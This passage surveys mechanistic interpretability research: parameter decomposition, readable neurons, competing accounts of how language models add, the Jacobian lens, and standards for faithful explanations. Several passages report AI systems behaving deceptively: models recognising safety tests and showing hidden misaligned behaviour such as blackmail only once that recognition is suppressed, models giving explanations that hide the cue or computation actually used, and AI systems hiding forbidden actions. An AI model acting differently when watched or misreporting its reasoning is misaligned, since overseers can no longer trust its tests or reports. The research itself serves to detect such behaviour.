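A prompt about brackets shows why the choice of ablation matters. After "< u , v", the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of parts from the first attention layer involved lowers this to 0.015, so the model needs them. But when Bushnaq and colleagues tested a circuit in the usual way, by switching off all the unneeded parts, removing the same set left the probability close to 1, which would have wrongly suggested that they were unnecessary. With adversarial ablation, removing the set lowered the probability to 0.021, much like in the original.

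### Rewiring the model by hand

If a part really carries out one step, changing it should change that step. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with the one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would predict surprised faces. The edit worked without retraining. They compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix.

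Compared with the hand edit, LoRA trained on ten examples caused fewer unwanted changes in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately picked a behaviour with a few dedicated parts. The edit shows that they understood what this part does well enough to redirect it, but it doesn't show that most behaviours would be as easy to change.

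Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, performed a stricter version of this test on a larger, 12-layer model. They found parts specific to "np" and "pd", the usual abbreviations for the Python libraries numpy and pandas, and swapped the output directions of two pairs of these parts. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most of its other predictions hardly changed. Training had included shrinking and removing parts, but never exchanging their outputs, so this success is better evidence that the parts work as described. However, they tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit.

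The method saves computation by decomposing only what the model needs for chosen inputs and leaving the rest in the remainder. For CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, it used about 7% of the computation required to decompose the whole four-layer model. The 1,638 parts it found reproduced the model's predictions on CSS fairly well but failed on other languages. However, if a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the method might find one and leave the other in the remainder.

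The full decomposition's main weakness is that a stronger adversary can break it. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could improve this, but they do not think complete robustness is the right goal, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from unused parts into a large effect that would almost never occur otherwise. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

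The decomposition is also not yet a full account of an algorithm. Its graphs show how strongly one part influences another, but calculating the output still requires the original model. In particular, the graphs don't explain how an MLP's non-linear function combines the parts' outputs. The first account of modular addition also lacked this explanation until researchers worked out how ReLU neurons multiply.

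### Can researchers read the neurons directly?

In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed as a working hypothesis that language models may not need to be taken apart at all. It came from Goodfire, where much of the research on parameter decomposition took place. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

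Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to mix unrelated things because the range of what they detect expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's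 strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

The repair figure is more relevant to faithfulness because it tests whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses. Detecting the right passage among random text is easier, since even a quite vague description could succeed. Neither test shows how neurons work together to produce an answer.

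*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about neurons, finding that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders but reconstruct activations instead of predicting a layer's output. In contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they used, even after they removed weak activations.

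Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier work focused too much on what makes a neuron fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases: the program is called John the Ripper, and the author is John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

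Even if most neurons are readable, an account may need a great many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's model, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token, and counting its neurons raised the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

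## How well have accounts of large language models been checked?

Addition is a good test of how far researchers have got in explaining how the parts of a large language model work together, because they have published at least four accounts of how such models add. Each account is based partly on interventions, but they describe the steps in very different terms.

### Rules, helices and parallel paths

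The oldest of the four accounts is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that models such as Llama-3-8B have no general procedure for addition. Instead, many MLP neurons each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron might respond when the first number is between 30 and 40, and another when both numbers are even. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they promote the right answer most strongly. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues tested it by ablating neurons according to the patterns they respond to, and concluded that the combined heuristics explain most of the models' accuracy.

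Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They approximated the activations for a number $a$ by

$$h(a) \approx C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \dots\right)^{\top},$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T_1, T_2, \dots$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with the number while each pair of waves goes round a circle, so together they trace a kind of helix. In this account, the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$, much as the Clock algorithm adds angles. Patching in activations built from the formula had much of the effect of patching in real ones. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark did not know exactly how the models produce the third helix from the first two.

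*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two parallel paths. One estimates the answer, and the other looks up its last digit using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so a fairly rough estimate is enough to pick out 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. That explanation was plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it did not match the graph.

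Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all the behaviours they studied.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays and hours. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps from August around a circle of twelve. The circle was a plausible alternative because earlier work had shown that language models place months and weekdays around circles.

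The model's mistakes already point away from a circle, on which passing December would be no harder than passing any other month.

| Task | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when the sum goes past its end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Feucht and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search at the last token of the prompt to find where the addition happens. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months to add between two questions had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer worked almost every time. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. Probes could not reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

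The work on parasite features showed that high scores from a search for directions are not enough evidence on their own. Feucht and colleagues ran a more convincing test by moving activations between tasks. They patched the state from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, and it never gave a month. "One month after January" and "six months after August" are both February, but their sums are 2 and 14. Patching from questions like these led to different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

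The patch also worked in the other direction. Patching in the state from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to unrelated questions about months, with a success rate close to its normal accuracy on months. Across months, weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%. The search fitted directions to each task separately and never trained on swaps between tasks, so it is less likely that the search itself created the connection.

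When the model gave the wrong month for a question, such as twenty months after October, patching into an addition prompt still revealed the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from converting the sum to a month.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions holding the answer. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These included almost all of the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours.

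These neurons form groups, each of which represents the sum as a wave with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the period-5 group indicates a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and the period-2 group indicates an even number. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and the vectors within a group add up to one that points at the angle for the answer.

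Several periods are useful for the same reason that the modulo-113 network needs several frequencies. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on a circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of a circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two period-2 neurons, the model assigned less probability to the right answer and more to its neighbours.

The periods may also explain the extra 100. All six divide 100 exactly, so waves with these periods have the same values for 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues offer a related explanation, that answering questions about months never requires the model to represent the hundreds.

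Multiplication is also easier to explain here than in the ReLU networks. Llama's neurons each compute two weighted sums of the residual stream $h$ and multiply them:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the starting point with one of these sums and the offset with the other. On ordinary addition, both sums in every neuron respond to both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues explain less about how those neurons work.

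Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. The rest of the model was intact in both tests, so the 86% measures how well the 28 neurons can replace the full MLP, not the share of the whole computation they explain.

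Steering gave weaker support. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the waves on addition alone, then used them to change the sum in the other tasks. The answers changed as predicted, but only after they made the waves ten times their normal size.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The heuristics and the waves could describe the same neurons at different levels. One of the 28 neurons combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics when viewed alone, but it also helps to set an angle together with the other period-5 neurons.

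Researchers still disagree about whether the collection of rules has an overall organisation. The experiment with the two period-2 neurons doesn't settle this, because removing a simple rule that promotes even answers would blur the output in the same way. The way the arrows add up is better evidence of organisation, since unrelated rules would not be expected to produce the correct angle for every sum. That evidence comes from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Nikankin and colleagues studied several models.

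The helix account and the 28 neurons fit together well, since they involve some of the same periods and both cover Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues fill part of the gap in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account by identifying the neurons that produce the waves for the sum.

Claude's two paths are harder to compare with the rest. The other models also represent the last digit and the rough size separately, using a wave with period 10 for the last digit and waves with long periods for the size. But a lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is a different mechanism from a wave that treats all digits alike. Claude may use a lookup table, or the transcoder may have turned a smooth pattern into separate entries, much as Olah's transcoder memorised a repeated point. Outside researchers cannot check which is true, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

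The wave and two-path accounts do not need a separate variable for the carry. This would fit with Sutter and colleagues' result, since they used rotations to look for such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B and did not find one.

Even the most detailed account has large gaps. Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama converts 14 into February, the step where it often fails. They tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards, so the mechanism for questions like "four months before July" could be different.

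### Reading intermediate values with the Jacobian lens

Feucht and colleagues needed several experiments to establish that the model had reached 14. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a quicker way to look for such values in large models, called the Jacobian lens. The lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text.

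An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream in a middle layer. It assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer, and it gives unreadable results in early ones. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

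The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the usual normalisation and unembedding gives a score for every token. The derivative on a single prompt would mix a direction's general meaning with its particular use in that context, and averaging is meant to leave only the general meaning.

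The lens also assigns a direction to each token, which allows a causal test. Suppose the lens showed "14" while a model worked out which month is six months after August. A researcher could swap the activation's coordinates along the directions for "14" and "15", say 3 and 0.5, and leave the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. If the model uses the value, its answer should change from February to March.

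Anthropic's researchers also report broader causal tests. When they suppressed the activity the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. In one safety test, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour.

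Another experiment tested the prediction that, if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation should affect its reasoning in another. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of words, but it shows only that the representations influence behaviour, not the steps by which they do so.

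The lens also misses most of the features that a model represents. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. A wave with period 5, for instance, has no obvious corresponding word, so the lens might show the sum without showing anything about how the model calculated it.

Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. The commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include one by Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt on a much older and smaller model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations.

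Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every position equal weight in its average, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The new version sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses a different method for tracing effects backwards through the network and filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it more reliably revealed the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

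### Are complete accounts worth pursuing?

In 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Since then, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models.

DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and other team members say that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. They list several obstacles:

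- Models spread concepts over many neurons and layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Models now act over many turns and use outside tools, so the algorithm to be explained extends far beyond a single run of the network.

The team now chooses a concrete task related to safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures success by results on that task. Its main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in certain tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing just two prompts, and did not need to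 know how the model recognises a test. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction.

Even a partial account of an algorithm needs to be checked for faithfulness. Researchers need evidence about what a direction represents, because subtracting it could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to test recognition. The team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting several directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead to more blackmail in the tests.

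Nanda, Engels and their co-authors still regard ambitious work as one bet among several, but want to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks instead of by how closely its explanations approximate the model. A practical task can itself test understanding, as when researchers try to discover a goal that someone else has deliberately trained into a model.

Critics doubt that this leaves enough room for basic science. One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how success is measured. It argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that look only at a model's outputs, so if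 both are judged on the same tasks, only research that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding.

A year later, Anthropic's team described its own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that researchers may soon learn less from what models write, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they did so.

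These questions suit a tool like the Jacobian lens, which can show that a model represents a test as fake without explaining how the model reached that conclusion. None of this shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Some of the two companies' reasons concern urgency, and these would apply even if complete accounts were achievable in the long run.

Other researchers continue to pursue such accounts. Goodfire, where several of Feucht's co-authors work, is still developing ways to divide up a model's weights and has argued that most neurons are readable as they are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the neuron results, welcomes the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it would apply to their unpublished architectures. The post also returns to the field's original aims, which included explaining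 what models do in unexpected situations and anticipating problems in future ones. Goodfire's finding that most weak activations can be removed with little loss is an average over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about rare situations in which one of those activations might matter.

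## What standards have been proposed, and must a faithful account be unique?

The Clock and coset disputes arose because different accounts fitted much of the same evidence. To find out how often this can happen, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible accounts (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Many of these accounts passed the usual tests perfectly.

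### Counting the accounts that pass

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An account of this network describes which simpler logic gates produce the answer and which neurons act as those gates.

In one search that started from the network, Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that got all the answers right. They then listed the ways each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates while still agreeing with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

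One circuit can have several readings. Suppose two neurons each hold the number of inputs that are 1, so their values are 0, 1 or 2. A neuron acts as an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and as an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so a researcher could call the first neuron OR and the second AND, or the reverse.

The other search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their gates. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and 159 different alignment maps had this perfect score.

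As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer accounts, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce the number further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

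These totals exaggerate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm as a separate account each time it appears in different neurons. But the two algorithms with perfect scores do conflict, and interchange interventions could not distinguish between them.

### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but researchers can compare the circuits that an automatic method finds on different data. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. The words came from one of four frequency ranges or from a mixture of all four, which made five conditions. Using three sets of prompts per condition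 for each model produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same condition had only about 39% of their combined connections in common, and two from different conditions had 37%. Yet they did much the same work:

- A circuit found with one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same condition.
- Connections found in only one condition improved accuracy in the others by 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
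- In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three conditions were enough for nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small Transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another, and the methods distinguished copying from recall.

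However, the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words correctly answered 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found with more common words correctly answered only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. Swapping the residual stream at the last position between conditions also changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a swap late in the network may only carry over the finished answer.

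Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices in searching for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Mahale tried thousands of combinations of published search methods, ablations and scores, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Which prompts one circuit got right barely predicted which ones the other got right. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones.

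The two results are compatible. Many of Mahale's circuits were poor. They had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the smallest got only about half the answers right. The combinations also used different ablations, which can require a circuit to solve different tasks. Researchers therefore have to test whether particular circuits are interchangeable before treating them as versions of one mechanism.

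### Looking for what recurs

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, suggests studying what independently trained networks have in common. The method looks for directions along which a layer's activations vary a lot and to which the output is also sensitive. Let each row of $H$ hold the activations on one input, measured from their average, and let the rows of $J$ hold the output's sensitivities to each activation. The method ranks directions using the matrix

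$$HJ^{\top},$$

which is large only where both conditions hold. The top directions form an "algorithmic core" if the network still works when a researcher keeps only them, and falls to about chance when she removes them.

Schiffman trained three small Transformers on sequences that move between four states with fixed probabilities. Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, but after a change of coordinates they had a correlation of about 0.99. Their dynamics were also nearly the same as those of the process that generated the sequences.

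In six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a single direction controlled whether verbs were singular or plural. Reversing it made GPT-2 Medium write "all men is created equal".

A shared core may reveal more about the task than about the algorithm, because any network that predicts the four-state sequences well has to capture the same probabilities. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza both place numbers around circles, so finding circles in every network would not show which algorithm each one uses. Schiffman acknowledges that showing a core is necessary, sufficient and controllable does not fully describe a mechanism.

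### One account, a class of accounts, or the simplest?

The best argument for demanding a single account is that rival accounts are often incomplete. In the XOR example, each of the two neurons can be read as computing either OR or AND, but a fuller account replaces both readings by showing that both neurons encode the number of ones. A fuller account also settled much of the coset dispute. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion that requires an account to cover every part of the network's state or give causal evidence that it can leave a part out, but they doubt that this will always produce a single account. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

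Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the best case for accepting a class of equivalent accounts instead of requiring a single one. They call two accounts equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. No fact about a network could then be a reason to choose one account over the other.

They also propose a way to check whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. A researcher makes a variant of the first network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to the variant's than to the second network's. The score is near 1 if the variant is closer about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

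Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, then built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored highly. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method could save work by letting researchers study a small model in place of a large one with the same algorithm. In language models, though, Sun and Toneva had to decide which parts didn't matter by relying on circuits that others had already found.

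The argument for preferring simple accounts is that a complicated enough account can fit anything. A lookup table or a very flexible alignment map will match most results whether or not it is right, but a short account that matches thousands of interventions could easily have failed to do so. It is difficult to choose a measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three, which can rank accounts differently: the number of things an account assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring simpler or sparser accounts still left more than one.

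Trained networks may not be simple either. Schiffman trained Transformers to add modulo 53, which in principle requires only one frequency. With continued weight decay after grokking, the networks kept adding frequencies until they approached the maximum of 26, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The simplest algorithm that gives the right answers would misdescribe those networks. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between accounts that have passed the same tests, but it can't replace tests that haven't been run.

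### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include simplicity in a broader framework for comparing accounts, which they developed partly in response to the coset dispute. An account must first be valid, meaning that it concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it, traces causes step by step and makes predictions that could fail. They then compare valid accounts by their "explanatory virtues", which they take from four approaches in the philosophy of science.

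| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The account makes the observed results likely |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given what researchers already know |
| Descriptiveness, power | It explains single observations well (power covers possible observations, not only actual ones) |
| Co-explanation, unification | It explains observations better together than one at a time (unification covers possible ones) |
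| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It is simple by one of the three measures |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts results that nobody used to build it |
| Falsifiability | Some result could prove it wrong |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Nomologicity | It appeals to general laws |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between valid accounts. An account $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

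$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. For example, an added exception might raise the first term by 2 and the complexity by 5, which lowers the total by 3. This discourages researchers from rescuing a failing account with one exception after another.

Circuits are a mixed success by these standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate them well on accuracy, consistency and falsifiability, since researchers can intervene on a circuit and see whether a prediction fails. Circuits do badly on unification and nomologicity, because researchers usually find one for a single task without explaining how it relates to others. They also rate poorly on fruitfulness, which fits the later finding that circuits often fail on new versions of the task used to find them.

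The framework helps identify what a method neglects, but it would not settle every dispute. Virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no fixed weights for trading accuracy against simplicity. Many of the formulas also apply only to accounts that assign probabilities to results, and few mechanistic accounts do.

### What would refute the claim?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes the more specific standard that a claim should name the variable involved and the result that would count against it. The standard was made for claims about self-explanation, which concern whether a model explaining an answer it has already given uses the information that caused the answer or invents a plausible reason.

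Each multiple-choice question in the experiments followed a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models tested almost never mentioned the cue in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh then looked for evidence that they still used it internally, and paired each kind of evidence with a control.

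| Evidence | Another possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for text in general | Try other components of similar importance |
| Patching in activations changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Patch from runs with a different cue or a neutral sentence |
| A direction predicts which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | Use a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels |

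In one model, a direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and changing it affected the explanation more than changing a random direction did. But changing a direction fitted to shuffled labels had an effect 61% to 76% as large. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue had named, and a random direction alone would have been too weak a control.

A failed test means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the variable through another route. Passing a test doesn't prove the claim either. A fourth model passed one test, but the edits compared differed in size, which could explain the result.

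The same kind of control can test accounts of algorithms. Sutter and colleagues used one on the parasite features in Llama and showed that the search could make a "carry" worth 3 as easily as one worth 10. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend more broadly that researchers who make causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were wrong. None of the 10 papers they first examined had a section on such assumptions.

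### Must an account hold on unfamiliar inputs?

In a discussion of cross-layer transcoders that skip steps, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange, who worked on the transcoders, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

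For instance, one way to multiply 23 by 14 is to add up 23 copies of 14, passing through 14, 28, 42 and so on. The method taught in school calculates 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230, then adds them. Both methods give 322, and they agree on every other pair of numbers too, so changing an intermediate value can distinguish them but testing more inputs can't. Of the two methods, only the school method produces 92. If a network uses that method, raising its stored 92 to 93 should change the answer to 323.

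Unfamiliar inputs are still a good way to find errors. The pruned circuits that chose a pronoun from the wrong person's gender looked right until they were tested on sentences where both people had the same gender. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that every confirmed claim about a capability should also pass its tests on inputs outside the usual distribution.

That requirement is sensible for a claim about a general capability, but it would be too strict for some accounts, because a network can use different algorithms for different inputs. Before the modulo-113 network grokked, a correct account of how it recalled memorised answers would have been faithful for the training questions, even though that account could not explain how a network adds two numbers it has never seen together.
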